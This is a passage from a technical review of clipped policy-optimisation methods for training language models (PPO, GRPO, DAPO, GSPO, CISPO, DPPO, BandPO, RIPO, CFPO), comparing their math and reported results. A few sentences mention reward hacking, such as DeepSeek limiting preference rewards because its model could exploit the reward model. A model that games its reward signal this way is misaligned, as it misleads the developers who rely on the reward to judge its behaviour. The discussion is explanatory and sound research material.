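For 1,000 tokens this gives $\lambda = 0.9975$. The critic's error at the last token then has a weight of about $e^{-1/0.4}\approx 8\%$ in the first token's advantage, regardless of response length. With a fixed $\lambda$, this weight shrinks as responses get longer.

In the larger comparisons, BPCO used one response per prompt and Dr. GRPO used 16, with the same total number of responses per round. Every method limited the update with DPPO, so the comparison tests the advantage estimate separately from that limit. BPCO beat both Dr. GRPO and an earlier critic-based recipe when the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on about 40,300 mathematics problems. It also beat Dr. GRPO on one version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and performed about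 as well on another.

Qi and colleagues also tried open-ended prompts, with another language model scoring responses against a written rubric. BPCO learned faster on these prompts, but Dr. GRPO eventually caught up. These results are reasonable evidence that critics aren't inherently unstable. The comparison matched the number of responses but didn't count the memory and computation that the critic needs, so it doesn't show which approach needs fewer computing resources. The recipe also assumes a known range of rewards, and a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons has no such range unless developers impose one.

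### Clip-Higher

DAPO, short for "decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimisation", keeps GRPO's advantages and gives the two clipping limits separate values:

$$\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\;1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\;1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}), \qquad \epsilon_{\text{low}}=0.2,\quad \epsilon_{\text{high}}=0.28.$$

*DAPO* (2025), a paper by ByteDance and Tsinghua University researchers, attributes a loss of diversity in their first GRPO runs to the upper clipping limit. Entropy fell quickly, and the responses in some groups became nearly identical, which left little to compare. With a symmetric clip range of 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its own gradient stops. The limit never affects a token with probability 0.9, because it would have to reach an impossible 1.08. Common tokens can therefore become nearly certain while rare ones can barely grow. Consistent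 with this explanation, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

Raising the limit to 1.28 lets the rare token reach 0.0128. The difference is tiny in one batch, but it compounds. If every batch sampled and favoured the token, and its probability always rose exactly to the limit, going from 1% to 10% would take 13 batches under a limit of 1.2 and 10 under 1.28. The researchers kept the lower limit at 0.8 because loosening it would let training push tokens' probabilities all the way to zero. The new range is also closer to symmetric on a logarithmic scale than the old one, since the reciprocal of 0.8 is 1.25.

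The evidence that Clip-Higher preserves entropy is stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy. DAPO's entropy curves differ clearly with and without it, and *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports the same benefit in another project. The accuracy results come from adding techniques one after another to a 32-billion-parameter model and testing it on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition.

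| Cumulative change | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Clip-Higher | 38 |
| Gradual penalty for excessive length | 41 |
| Equal weight for every token in the group | 42 |
| Dynamic sampling | 50 |

Clip-Higher added two points, or a little over half a problem in a 30-problem competition. The gain might have been different if the researchers had added the techniques in another order. The largest gain came from dynamic sampling, which replaces prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong. This result may not carry over to other settings. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, Lian (2025) trained the same model with each method on an arithmetic game and got the best results from DAPO without dynamic sampling.

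### DeepSeek-R1's clip range of 10

DeepSeek had already used a far looser setting. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on its best-known reasoning model, gives a GRPO clip ratio $\epsilon$ of 10 for the first stage of reinforcement learning. If $\epsilon$ has its usual meaning, the limits on the probability ratio are −9 and 11. The ratio is never negative, so the lower limit has no effect, and a token with a negative advantage always keeps its gradient. A token with a positive advantage loses its gradient only after becoming more than eleven times as likely, which requires an old probability below 1/11, or about 9%.

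Clipping was therefore nearly disabled, and other settings had to limit the updates. DeepSeek split each batch of 8,192 responses into 16 minibatches and used each only once, at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$. The KL coefficient was only 0.001, and the developers replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps.

DeepSeek-R1 shows that a very large model can train successfully with almost no ratio clipping. But the paper warns that a lower clipping threshold can remove the gradient from many tokens and hurt performance, and that a higher one may make training unstable.

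### One ratio for the whole response

Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) changes what the ratio measures. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, describe the method, which Alibaba's Qwen team used to train its Qwen3 models. They kept GRPO's advantages but gave each response a single ratio:

$$s_i(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|} = \Big(\prod_t \rho_{i,t}\Big)^{1/|y_i|}.$$

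The ratio $s_i$ is the geometric mean of the token ratios, as *HISPO* (2026) points out. The objective applies PPO's minimum to $s_i$, so clipping removes either all of a response's gradient or none of it. If a response isn't clipped, all its tokens have the same weight.

The root matters because a product of hundreds of ratios varies widely. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) writes GRPO with a whole-response ratio and no root, though the notation may only be shorthand. Taken literally, with a clip range of 0.2, that formula would stop reinforcing a good response of 1,000 tokens once its tokens had become about 0.018% more likely on average.

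With the root, GSPO's ratios stay very close to 1, so its clip range has to be narrow. Zheng and colleagues set the limits 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 in their tuned GRPO baseline. A 1,000-token response reaches GSPO's limits when its probability has fallen to 0.74 times or risen to 1.49 times its old value. For 10,000 tokens the figures are 0.05 and 55, so the same setting lets the probability of a long response change far more.

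Zheng and colleagues justify the change by arguing that the unit of optimisation should match the unit of reward, which is the whole response. They also argue that GRPO misuses importance sampling, because it draws only one token from each next-token distribution and a weighted average needs many samples. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because one weighted sample is noisy but correct on average, and a batch contains many of them. GSPO's weight isn't the correct one for a whole response either. In the 1,000-token example, the correct weight at the upper limit is 1.49, while GSPO uses 1.0004.

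*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compares training Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics using GSPO's clipping with and without the sequence weights. The learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that the weights hardly matter and that the benefit comes from deciding whether to drop each response as a whole.

In tests on mathematics and programming, GSPO clipped about a hundred times as large a share of tokens as GRPO did, yet learned faster with the same amount of computation. Its biggest practical gain was with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. After one update to such a model, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same response changed, which made individual token ratios fluctuate. To converge, GRPO needed an extra procedure that reused the experts chosen before the update.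 GSPO didn't need this procedure because fluctuations in single tokens mostly average out over a response.

*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that a shared ratio hides differences between tokens and that narrow clipping limits may hinder learning. But GRPO already gives every token in a response the same advantage, so with GRPO's advantages, GSPO mainly loses the ability to clip one token whose probability has changed too much while still training on the rest. Zheng and colleagues offer a token-level version of the objective for tasks where developers want advantages to vary within a response, such as long multi-turn exchanges.

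### Capping the weight and keeping the gradient

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) takes the opposite approach. MiniMax's engineers made 16 rounds of updates on each batch and found that clipping removed tokens they wanted to keep. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck" often mark a change in the reasoning. The base model seldom used them, so the first update could easily raise their ratios past the limit, and they then contributed nothing to the remaining rounds. Raising the upper limit, as DAPO does, helped less in this set-up.

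Their method, CISPO (clipped importance-sampling weight policy optimisation), caps the ratio but treats the capped value as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. In the experiments the engineers set only an upper cap, so the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min(\rho_t,\,1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\big].$$

CISPO keeps the log-probability outside the clip, so every token keeps a gradient. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) therefore classifies it as truncated importance sampling, a standard method that limits extreme weights to reduce noise but introduces some bias.

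The next table gives the weight on a token's gradient under four rules, using a cap of 1.28 for CISPO as an illustration.

| Advantage | Ratio | GRPO, 0.2 | DAPO, 0.2 and 0.28 | DeepSeek-R1, 10 | CISPO, cap 1.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.25 | 0 | +2.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| +2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | +3.0 | +2.56 |
| +2 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2.56 |
| −2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| −2 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 | −2.56 |
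| −2 | 50 | −100 | −100 | −100 | −2.56 |

When a bad token's ratio has become enormous, CISPO still pushes its probability down moderately, whereas dual clipping removes the gradient. But CISPO has no stopping point, so it keeps pushing up the probability of a good token that is already twelve times as likely as before. The cap limits only the strength of each push, and the total change depends on the learning rate and the number of updates. MiniMax's engineers also describe a more general formula that restores PPO's mask, which would let developers combine the cap with a stopping point.

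CISPO matched DAPO's AIME 2024 score in half as many steps, using the same mathematics data and 32-billion-parameter base model. Training could still become unstable. When MiniMax extended responses towards 80,000 tokens, the ends of some turned into garbled text. MiniMax traced this to long failed responses, which carried too much weight because every token counted equally. Its fixes included lowering CISPO's cap and restoring some averaging within each response, which Dr. GRPO removes to prevent length bias.

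### What developers have tried with preference rewards

Nearly all of these comparisons use mathematics or code, where a program can check the answer. Unlike a reward model, a checker stays reliable however far the policy moves. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* gives this difference as a reason for dropping the KL penalty, and both DAPO and CISPO omit it. Using either recipe unchanged in RLHF would therefore remove a penalty that still helps keep the policy where the reward model is reliable.

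*Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) includes one small test with a learned reward. The test trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data and used a separate network to score the responses. GRPO reached a competitive reward, but its KL divergence from the reference policy grew from about 0.25 to 0.74 over 400 iterations, 2.1 times the drift of the paper's own method. The paper attributes this to the lack of an anchor to the reference policy, so the result is about leaving out the KL penalty and provides little evidence about GRPO's clipping.

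Large developers have used clipped objectives with learned rewards, but usually in runs that also used other rewards. DeepSeek-R1's second reinforcement learning stage lasted 1,700 steps and kept most of the first stage's settings. DeepSeek added preference rewards only in the last 400 steps because it found that longer exposure could lead the model to exploit the reward model. The preferences behind the helpfulness score came from another DeepSeek model's judgements. In its full-scale training of M1 with CISPO, MiniMax started with checkable tasks and gradually mixed in open-ended ones such as creative writing, where a reward model compared each response with a reference answer and scored it −1, 0 or 1. However, MiniMax compared CISPO with GRPO and DAPO only on mathematics.

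Other recipes do not use clipped reinforcement learning to train on preferences. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training with a modified GRPO only on prompts whose responses a program can check, an approach chosen over RLHF to avoid the noise of a reward model. *Glasseek* (2026) uses GSPO to train agents that search for information. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, recommends teaching taste and safety with direct preference optimisation (DPO) before using GSPO on task rewards, so that the model has guardrails before training pushes it hard to complete tasks. DPO trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model, newly generated responses or a clipped ratio.

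In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) describe online reinforcement learning for checkable problems and preference optimisation for open-ended ones as two largely disconnected tracks. They try to rejoin them by replacing the single reward score with a richer model of preferences. Developers who still use a clipped objective with human preferences can find several plausible settings in published recipes, but hardly any controlled evidence for choosing among them.

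## Does clipping keep the model inside a trust region, and what could replace it?

TRPO measures how far each proposed update would move the policy, and its line search rejects steps that go too far. PPO has no such check, and clipping only removes individual tokens' contributions to the gradient, so how far the policy moves also depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and anything else that affects the weight updates.

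### What clipping leaves unlimited

In the earlier two-token example, A has a probability of 0.2 and an advantage of +0.8, B has a probability of 0.8 and an advantage of −0.2, and a single weight sets both probabilities. With a clip range of 0.2, clipping removes A's gradient once A's probability passes 0.24, but B's gradient keeps pushing B's probability down until it falls to 0.64. Because the two probabilities sum to 1, small steps raise A's probability to 0.36, a ratio of 1.8. In a language model this happens across a batch, because every token's probability depends on the same weights.

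Clipping has no effect on the first step with a new batch, so a large first step can take the policy outside the range. The gradient in the example is 0.16, and a learning rate of 10 would take A from 0.2 to 0.55 in one step. A's ratio would then be 2.8 and B's would be 0.56. Clipping would remove the gradient for both tokens, so the remaining steps on the batch would change nothing, and the next batch would start with A at 0.55.

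For this reason, Tan, Toledo and colleagues write in *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) that the clipped objective doesn't define a formal trust region. They also tested whether PPO's updates are the right size by multiplying the total weight change from each round by a constant. On two of three suites of simulated control problems, a tuned constant other than 1 improved scores by 5–10% over a heavily tuned PPO baseline.

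*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) gives older evidence that PPO's steps can go wrong in the way a trust region should prevent. The researchers trained a simulated humanoid robot and compared the surrogate objective with the true reward along the direction of each update. Early in training, the two rose together. Later, PPO's steps raised the surrogate but lowered the true reward, even with far more data per update. With that much data, the surrogate matched the true reward much better along TRPO's steps. The experiments made ten passes through each batch, so the policy had more room to drift than it usually has in language-model training.

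### Mirror learning

The usual justification for PPO is that it approximates TRPO. Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022), in *Mirror Learning*, accept that PPO breaks TRPO's limits and defend it another way. They describe a family of algorithms that choose the new policy by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A_{\text{old}}(s,a)\big]-\mathfrak{D}(\pi\mid s)\Big].$$

This is the simplest version, in which the same distribution of states weights both terms. The drift $\mathfrak{D}$ penalizes changes to the policy. It can take almost any form, provided that it is never negative and that its value and gradient are both zero at the old policy. Restricting the search to a neighbourhood of the old policy is optional.

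PPO belongs to this family because its objective is the ordinary surrogate minus a cost:

$$\min\big(\rho A,\,\mathrm{clip}(\rho)A\big)=\rho A-\max\big(0,\,[\rho-\mathrm{clip}(\rho)]\,A\big).$$

*SeeUPO* (2026) uses the average of the last term as PPO's drift. With an advantage of +2, a ratio of 1.5 and a clip range of 0.2, the surrogate is 3.0 and the last term is 0.6. Subtracting gives PPO's clipped value, 2.4. The term is zero inside the clip range, so its average satisfies the conditions for a drift.

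The guarantee is that the expected reward never falls from one update to the next and converges to the best possible value. To see why it never falls, suppose that in every state the new policy does at least as well on the clipped objective as the old policy, which scores zero. The surrogate in each state equals the new policy's average advantage there and is never below the clipped objective, so this average is at least zero. By the performance difference identity, the change in expected reward is the sum of these averages over the states the new policy visits, so it can't be negative, even if the two policies are far apart.

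The theorem requires exact advantages, exact maximisation and the ability to set the next-token probabilities in each state separately. A practical algorithm instead uses sample averages and gradient ascent on a neural network, as *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) notes. In the warning example, one weight controls both places where a warning can go. The clipped objective peaks at $q=0.36$, where the expected reward is 0.46, up from 0.32. But for responses that already contain a warning, the expected score falls from 0.80 to 0.64. The condition fails in that state, so the theorem doesn't cover this update, even though the update is good.

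Kuba and colleagues suggest that PPO's practical success follows directly from these theoretical properties. That seems too strong, because the theorem also holds when the drift is zero everywhere, which means no clipping. Under its assumptions, an unclipped update would pick the best token in each state, and the reward would still never fall. The theorem shows that clipping is compatible with steady improvement, but not why clipped training would work better than unclipped training.

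### Convergence when PPO reuses data

Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, also set the link with TRPO aside. They treat PPO as ordinary policy-gradient ascent in which the first step on each batch follows the true gradient and the later steps follow a biased one. They prove that the bias is at most a constant $R$ times the distance between the current and old weights. For training with exact gradients, a learning rate $\eta$, and $C$ batches of $K$ steps each, they show that

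$$\min\|\nabla J\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2\Delta_0}{\eta CK}+\frac{\eta^2}{6}(K-1)(2K-1)R^2G^2,$$

where the minimum is over all steps of training, $\Delta_0$ is the gap between the initial and the best possible expected reward, and $G$ is another constant. The first term shrinks as training goes on. The second is the price of reusing data. It is zero with one step per batch, and it grows fivefold when the number of steps rises from four to eight. Halving the learning rate cuts it to a quarter. A further theorem covers sampled data that the software reshuffles in each epoch.

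The result shows that training reaches a point where the gradient is small, but the policy at that point may not be the best one. It assumes bounded rewards, advantage estimates with limited error, a small learning rate, and log-probabilities whose gradients are bounded and change smoothly with the weights. It applies to a simplified clip that drops a token whenever its ratio leaves the range in either direction, whereas PPO keeps the gradient of a token whose ratio has moved in the wrong direction for its advantage.

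In this analysis, a small learning rate and few steps limit the bias. That fits the robot experiments by Engstrom and colleagues, in which PPO without clipping performed well on two of three robots once they lowered the learning rate.

### A single ratio says little about the whole distribution

The policy may have moved far from the old one even if every sampled ratio stayed inside the clip range. The total variation between the two policies is half the average of $|\rho-1|$ under the old policy, and PPO's test, $|\rho-1|\le\epsilon$, estimates that average from a single sampled token. Qi and colleagues argue that this estimate is especially poor for language models, because most tokens in their vocabularies are very unlikely. Their two examples assume that the token whose probability rises has a positive advantage and the token whose probability falls has a negative one.

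| Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Effect of a clip range of 0.2 | Probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | Removes the gradient | 0.0099 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | None | 0.19 |

The common token's change moves 19 times as much probability as the rare token's, but only the rare token's change triggers clipping. Half of $|\rho-1|$, used as an estimate of total variation, is 49.5 for the rare token, although total variation can't exceed 1. For the common token it is 0.096, about half the true value. The 0.19 that the common token lost went to tokens whose combined probability was 0.01, so that probability grew twentyfold. This growth affects PPO's objective only if one of those tokens is sampled, which happens 1% of the time.

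Two experiments support the complaint about rare tokens. Li, Wang and colleagues (*BandPO*, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and recorded which tokens hit the clipping limits. With fixed limits, tokens with a probability below 0.2 that hit the upper limit accounted for about 20% of all clipping. With standard symmetric clipping, their share reached 60% in the first 50 steps, when entropy was falling fastest.

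Qi and colleagues removed the clipping limits only for tokens with a probability below 0.1 under the old policy. A 1.7-billion-parameter model then learned mathematics clearly faster than with DAPO's limits. Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but hardly sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit sped up early learning, but entropy later collapsed and the reward fell. This complicates DAPO's case for loosening only the upper limit, since learning seems to benefit from loosening both limits for low-probability tokens.

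Clipping rare tokens still has some benefit. Without it, a rare token with an advantage of +2 and a ratio of 100 would have a gradient weight of 200 and could dominate the update, even though very little probability has moved.

### DPPO measures the divergence directly

Qi and colleagues propose divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), which keeps PPO's mask but changes the test:

$$M_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \hat A_t(\rho_t-1)>0 \text{ and } D_t>\delta,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

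Here $D_t$ is the divergence between the old and current next-token distributions, and $\delta$ is a threshold. A token loses its gradient only if $D_t$ exceeds $\delta$ and the token's probability has moved in the direction its advantage favours.

Computing the full divergence takes too much memory, so DPPO approximates it. The binary version treats the sampled token as one outcome and merges all other tokens into a second:

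$$D^{\text{TV}}_t=\big|\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)-\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\big|.$$

The KL version is $p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$, where $p$ and $q$ are the sampled token's old and new probabilities. Both versions can be computed from numbers that PPO already has.

The top-K version keeps the old policy's $K$ most likely tokens separate, adds the sampled token if it isn't among them, and merges the rest. It detects changes that the binary version misses. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and an update swaps the probabilities of the last two. If the sampled token is the first one, the binary total variation is 0, while the top-3 version gives the correct 0.2. Merging tokens never increases the measured divergence, so both approximations are lower bounds. In mathematics training, Qi and colleagues found that the binary version did about as well as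 the top-K version with $K=20$.

In the examples above, the rare token's change of 0.0099 is far below DPPO's usual thresholds of 0.15 to 0.2. The common token's change of 0.19 exceeds a threshold of 0.15 but not one of 0.2.

DPPO measures policy change better than ratio clipping does, and the DPPO paper reports more stable training with it. But it still isn't a hard constraint. Like PPO, it can't limit the first step on a batch, and it doesn't pull back a policy that has already moved too far. The formula also doesn't cap the weight of a rare token that passes the test.

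### Clip ranges that depend on the token's probability

Another approach keeps the ratio and gives each token its own limits. BandPO, short for "band-constrained policy optimisation", starts from a trust region around the old policy and asks how high or low one token's ratio could go without leaving it. In principle this is a search over the probabilities of the entire vocabulary. Li and colleagues prove that the extreme cases always rescale all the other tokens by the same factor, which leaves a single unknown. For total variation and the chi-squared divergence (the average of $(\rho-1)^2$), the limits are

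$$\text{TV: } 1\pm\frac{\delta}{p}, \qquad\qquad \chi^2\text{: } 1\pm\sqrt{\frac{\delta(1-p)}{p}},$$

cut off where the probability would fall below 0 or rise above 1. The TV limits are the same test as DPPO's binary version, since $|\rho-1|\le\delta/p$ means that the probability has changed by at most $\delta$. For KL divergence there is no such formula, so the software finds the limits numerically or looks them up in a table.

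Riemannian isometric policy optimisation (RIPO), from Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Euclidean Clipping*, reaches a similar rule through an approximation. For small changes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\approx\tfrac12\sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a)\,(\rho_a-1)^2.$$

At PPO's limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.8 contributes 0.016 to this sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 contributes 0.0002. RIPO gives every token the same allowance, so a token with old probability $p$ has the range

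$$|\rho-1|\le\sqrt{\delta/p}.$$

The next table gives the probability at which a token loses its gradient under each rule. The first three columns are for tokens with a positive advantage, and the last is for a token with a negative advantage.

| Rule | Rising from 0.0001 | Rising from 0.01 | Rising from 0.8 | Falling from 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, $\epsilon=0.2$ | 0.00012 | 0.012 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
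| DPPO, binary TV, $\delta=0.15$ | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| BandPO, KL, $\delta=0.05$ | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| RIPO, $\delta=0.05$ | 0.0023 | 0.032 | Never | 0.77 |

The settings for BandPO and RIPO are the defaults in their papers. All three alternatives let the probabilities of rare tokens change more than PPO does. DPPO and BandPO restrict common tokens more tightly than PPO, but RIPO at its default doesn't. Its range is never narrower than 0.22, so it is looser than a clip range of 0.2 for every token. It would allow the fall from 0.99 to 0.80 because it counts only the sampled token's term in the sum, which is 0.018 for this fall. The tokens that absorb the lost probability contribute far more, and the actual KL divergence is at least 0.18.

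Cai and colleagues illustrate RIPO with $\delta=0.02$, which tightens the range for tokens with a probability above 0.5. At that setting, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 40.8 on AIME 2024, against 43.8 at the default and 31.7 with GRPO, so looser limits can't explain the whole gain. Over seven mathematics competitions, the same model averaged 38.5 with RIPO, 30.6 with DAPO and 28.5 with GRPO. RIPO's clip also beat the standard one in PPO with a critic, but by only 1.2 to 3.1 points on a test of school mathematics.

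BandPO's gains were smaller. In Li and colleagues' tests of four models on three mathematics competitions, it raised the average score by 2.4 to 4.4 points over GRPO and by 0.8 to 3.1 over GRPO with DAPO's limits. In the 3-billion-parameter model, BandPO clipped about as many tokens as standard clipping but almost never stopped a rare token's probability from rising, and entropy settled at about 0.2 instead of 0.02. The benefit seems to have come from clipping different tokens rather than fewer.

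All these scores come from problems with checkable answers. Neither paper tests its rule with a reward model trained on human preferences. In that setting, giving rare tokens more room might also make it easier for the policy to find odd text that the reward model scores too highly.

### A penalty that pulls the ratio back

Simple policy optimisation (SPO) replaces the clip with a quadratic penalty. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, adapted it to language models under the name CFPO, using advantages computed without a critic. The contribution of each token is

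$$\rho_t\hat A_t-\frac{|\hat A_t|}{2\epsilon}(\rho_t-1)^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\rho_t$ to zero gives $\rho_t=1+\epsilon$ for a positive advantage and $\rho_t=1-\epsilon$ for a negative one, so the best ratio is at the edge of PPO's clip range. PPO's objective is flat beyond that edge, while this one decreases, so its gradient pushes the ratio back. The table repeats the six cases from the section on the clipped objective, with $\epsilon=0.2$.

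| Advantage | Ratio | Gradient weight, PPO | Gradient weight, SPO and CFPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.6 | +1.2 | +3.6 |
| +2 | 1.1 | +2.2 | +1.1 |
| +2 | 1.5 | 0 | −4.5 |
| −2 | 0.6 | 0 | +1.2 |
| −2 | 1.1 | −2.2 | −3.3 |
| −2 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −10.5 |

Where PPO gives a token zero weight, CFPO's penalty pushes the token's probability ratio back toward the clipping range. The penalty also weakens updates inside the range, which is probably why Çağatan and colleagues saw the reward rise more slowly than with GRPO at first, before reaching a similar level. They also report that CFPO remained stable when they reused each batch more.

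The penalty still needs a small learning rate. Its gradient is zero on the first step with a batch, so that step is the same as PPO's. In the two-token example, a learning rate of 10 would still raise A's probability from 0.2 to 0.55. The pull back would then be about ten times as strong as the original push, so the next step would reduce A's probability to almost nothing.

The penalty also uses the probability ratio, so the objection about rare tokens is even stronger here. If other updates raised a rare token's ratio to 100 and its advantage were +2, its weight would be −98,800.

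In practice, Çağatan and colleagues' penalty is closer to a KL penalty, though they present it as a consequence of limiting total variation. The average of $(\rho-1)^2$ is the chi-squared divergence, which is about twice the KL divergence for small changes. If all the advantages in a state had the same size, the penalty would be roughly $|\hat A|/\epsilon$ times the KL divergence from the old policy. This closely resembles the fixed KL penalty that Schulman and colleagues tested in 2017, which scored somewhat lower than clipping at its best setting. The main difference is that the new penalty grows with the size of the advantage.

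### A smoother edge: the PPO-OR study

Çağatan and colleagues blame clipping's zero-gradient regions for several problems in large-scale training, including instability and reward hacking. In *OR Else*, Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026) respond to this kind of criticism by arguing that the zero-gradient region is an intentional part of PPO and not in itself a defect, since a token that has moved far enough is supposed to stop contributing. They focus on the edge of the region, where PPO's gradient drops abruptly to zero.

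Their alternative, called Output Reset (OR), works with the logarithm of the ratio. Each token's loss is

$$\Big[\max\big(0,\;\alpha-\mathrm{sign}(\hat A_t)\log\rho_t\big)\Big]^2.$$

With $\alpha=0.2$, a token with a positive advantage has a loss of 0.04 at a ratio of 1. The loss and its gradient fall smoothly to zero as $\log\rho_t$ rises to 0.2, and stay there for larger values. Besides smoothing the edge, OR ignores the size of the advantage and uses only its sign, so a token that did slightly better than expected gets the same push as one that did far better.

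The study compared PPO and GRPO with versions that differed only in using this loss. All four methods trained Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct model on prompts from Anthropic's hh-rlhf preference data. Training ran for 500 batches of four prompts, with four passes through each batch and three random seeds per method. The GRPO runs compared only two responses per prompt, the most that one consumer graphics card could handle. A single reward model, trained on 8,000 comparisons from the same dataset, scored every run.

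| Method | Final reward score (mean ± standard deviation) | Average size of $\log\rho$ near the end |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.195 ± 0.110 | 0.3–0.5 |
| PPO-OR | 0.500 ± 0.158 | 0.3–0.5 |
| GRPO | 0.488 ± 0.080 | 5–13 |
| GRPO-OR | 0.457 ± 0.027 | 5–13 |

OR raised PPO's score by 0.305 and lowered GRPO's by 0.031. The PPO difference is about 2.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but weak evidence with three runs per method. On the reward model's scale, a gap of 0.305 means a person would prefer the higher-scoring response 58% of the time. The reward model was poor, and its rankings matched only 60–61% of human choices even on its training data. Rane and colleagues didn't tune the methods separately or ask people to judge the responses.

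The gain in the PPO pair may come from OR discarding differences in advantage size, rather than from its smoother edge. In PPO, the critic gives each token an advantage of a different size. When GRPO compares two responses and divides by their standard deviation, the two advantages are always equal in size and opposite in sign, so ignoring their size loses nothing. Ignoring size therefore had an effect only in the PPO pair, where the score rose, and the study doesn't separate that effect from the effect of the smoother edge.

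The last column shows how well clipping kept the policy close. A clip range of 0.2 corresponds to limits of −0.22 and +0.18 on $\log\rho$. With ordinary PPO the average movement was 0.3 to 0.5, outside both limits. In the GRPO runs it was at least 5, and a movement of 5 changes a token's probability by a factor of about 150. OR didn't consistently reduce the drift in either pair, and Rane and colleagues consider this drift the main problem their study leaves unsolved. The exact figures for GRPO-OR may be unreliable, because its loss ended near zero but should be large if many tokens had moved so far in the wrong direction.

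The KL penalty may have caused part of the drift. The PPO runs had it in the reward. The GRPO runs had it in the loss, as the plain log-ratio between the current and reference policies (the K1 estimator), whose gradient is zero on average at the first step. On later steps it does harm, because the tokens still come from the old policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big]=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

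The first term on the right is fixed, so this loss can fall only if the divergence between the old and current policies grows. A term meant to keep the model near its starting point was therefore pushing it away from the policy that generated the batch. Neither clipping nor OR could prevent this, because both act only on the reward part of the gradient.

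## When does training become unstable without clipping?

Removing the clip has had different effects in published experiments. In *Back to Basics*, researchers at Cohere removed it from PPO in RLHF, and the reward stayed about the same or rose slightly. When Qi and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics with no limit on its updates, training collapsed even at a very low learning rate.

Training can be called unstable in two senses. The reward can fall, often to almost nothing, or it can keep rising while the responses get worse. Clipping is meant to prevent the first failure. It has much less effect on the second, which can build up over thousands of small updates that all stay within the clipping limits.

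### An RLHF run without the clip

The Cohere researchers trained Llama-7B with PPO on Anthropic's dialogue data, with and without clipping, and the two reward curves were much the same. Across all their combinations of model and dataset, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss in an average batch. Training didn't suffer when they removed the probability ratio as well and set $\lambda=1$, which leaves an ordinary policy gradient with a critic as its baseline.

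They attribute the result to RLHF starting from a model that already writes well, whereas the robot controllers in the early PPO experiments started from random weights. After the first token of a response, their SFT model put about 60% of its probability on a single token and more than 90% on the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. They argue that with so few plausible choices, large and noisy updates are unlikely to do much damage.

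The model that collapsed in Qi and colleagues' tests had also been through extensive training, so a good starting point can't fully explain why training sometimes stays stable without clipping. The settings in *Back to Basics* suggest a simpler explanation. Training took only two gradient steps on each batch, with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Every probability ratio is 1 at the first step, so clipping could act only at the second.

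Suppose each step raises a certain token's probability by 5%. Its ratio is 1.05 at the second step, below a clip limit of 1.2. It passes the limit at the fifth step and would reach about 2.1 by the sixteenth without a clip. Removing the clip therefore has no effect on this token if training stops after two steps, but has a large effect if training continues for sixteen.

The experiment also turned off clipping of the critic's predictions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratio clip. It kept a KL penalty towards the reference policy, with a coefficient of 0.10 on the dialogue data.

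### How two libraries count updates

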